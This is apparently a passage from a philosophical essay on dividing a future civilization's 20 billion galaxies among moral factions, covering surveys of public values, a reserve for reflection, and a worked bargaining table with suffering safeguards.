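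A newer survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), found that US adults were wary of unchecked progress towards systems that could match or exceed the best human experts. Three quarters wanted strong regulation. These findings are relevant to who should decide and how quickly, but not to how the galaxies should be used.

Neither survey could show how many galaxies a person's aims require. Someone who wants a civilization to strive for happiness may be content with one happy planet or may want 20 billion happy galaxies. A question about gambles would reveal more. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* offers a choice between a certain common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. It reports intuitions that strongly favour the certain utopia. A person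 who made that choice consistently would value the utopia at more than a tenth of the best future, which is far from a linear view. She might instead have trouble imagining the best future, so a survey should describe it in different ways to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers.

Even a perfect survey would leave out the new minds and the animals. It would also report opinions people formed before the period of reflection that the reserve is for.

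### A worked allocation

Suppose the founders have 20 billion galaxies and face 1,000 different views that are as easy to satisfy as the gardener's. They give each one 200,000 galaxies, which takes 1% of the share and gets each view more than 99.999% of its maximum. The founders then put half of the remainder, 9.9 billion galaxies, into a reserve for 10,000 years.

Hedonists and objective-list theorists each have a claim to 40% of the other 9.9 billion galaxies, and a suffering-focused faction has a claim to 20%. As in the earlier example, the suffering-focused faction gives up its share in return for safeguards in every settled galaxy, including those in the reserve when it opens. The safeguards use 5% of the energy and remove 90% of the suffering. The table shows the first two factions' scores as percentages of what each could achieve with all 9.9 billion galaxies, and suffering as a percentage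 of what those galaxies would contain if people settled all of them without safeguards.

| Arrangement | Hedonists | Objective-list theorists | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three slices, one of them empty | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Two equal slices with safeguards | 47.5% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| One 60% hybrid society with safeguards | 57% | 57% | 9.5% |

All three factions prefer the second arrangement to the first. The third requires a hybrid that may not exist, so the founders should plan on the second and treat any hybrid as a bonus.

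The trade can still benefit all three factions if the numbers are far off. The first two gain as long as the safeguards take less than 20% of the energy. The suffering-focused faction gains if the safeguards remove more than about 16% of the suffering, assuming they still take 5% of the energy. The 1% for easily satisfied views would also be enough for many more of them, since a million such views could get 99% of their maximum from half a percent of the share.

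The result depends much more on what would happen without a deal. If the suffering-focused faction could stop all settlement, it would have no reason to accept the 9.5%. The founders should base each faction's no-deal outcome on what it would have done with nobody to bargain with, because otherwise a faction could improve its terms by threatening to create misery.

If the suffering-focused faction had no claim, the safeguards would depend on how much the other two factions cared about suffering. MacAskill estimates in draft work that a morally uncertain person should give suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. If suffering would otherwise make up 0.05% of welfare, a hedonist using the upper figure would spend at most 0.5% of her energy on safeguards that removed nine tenths of that suffering. The suffering-focused faction's 20% claim raises this share to 5%.
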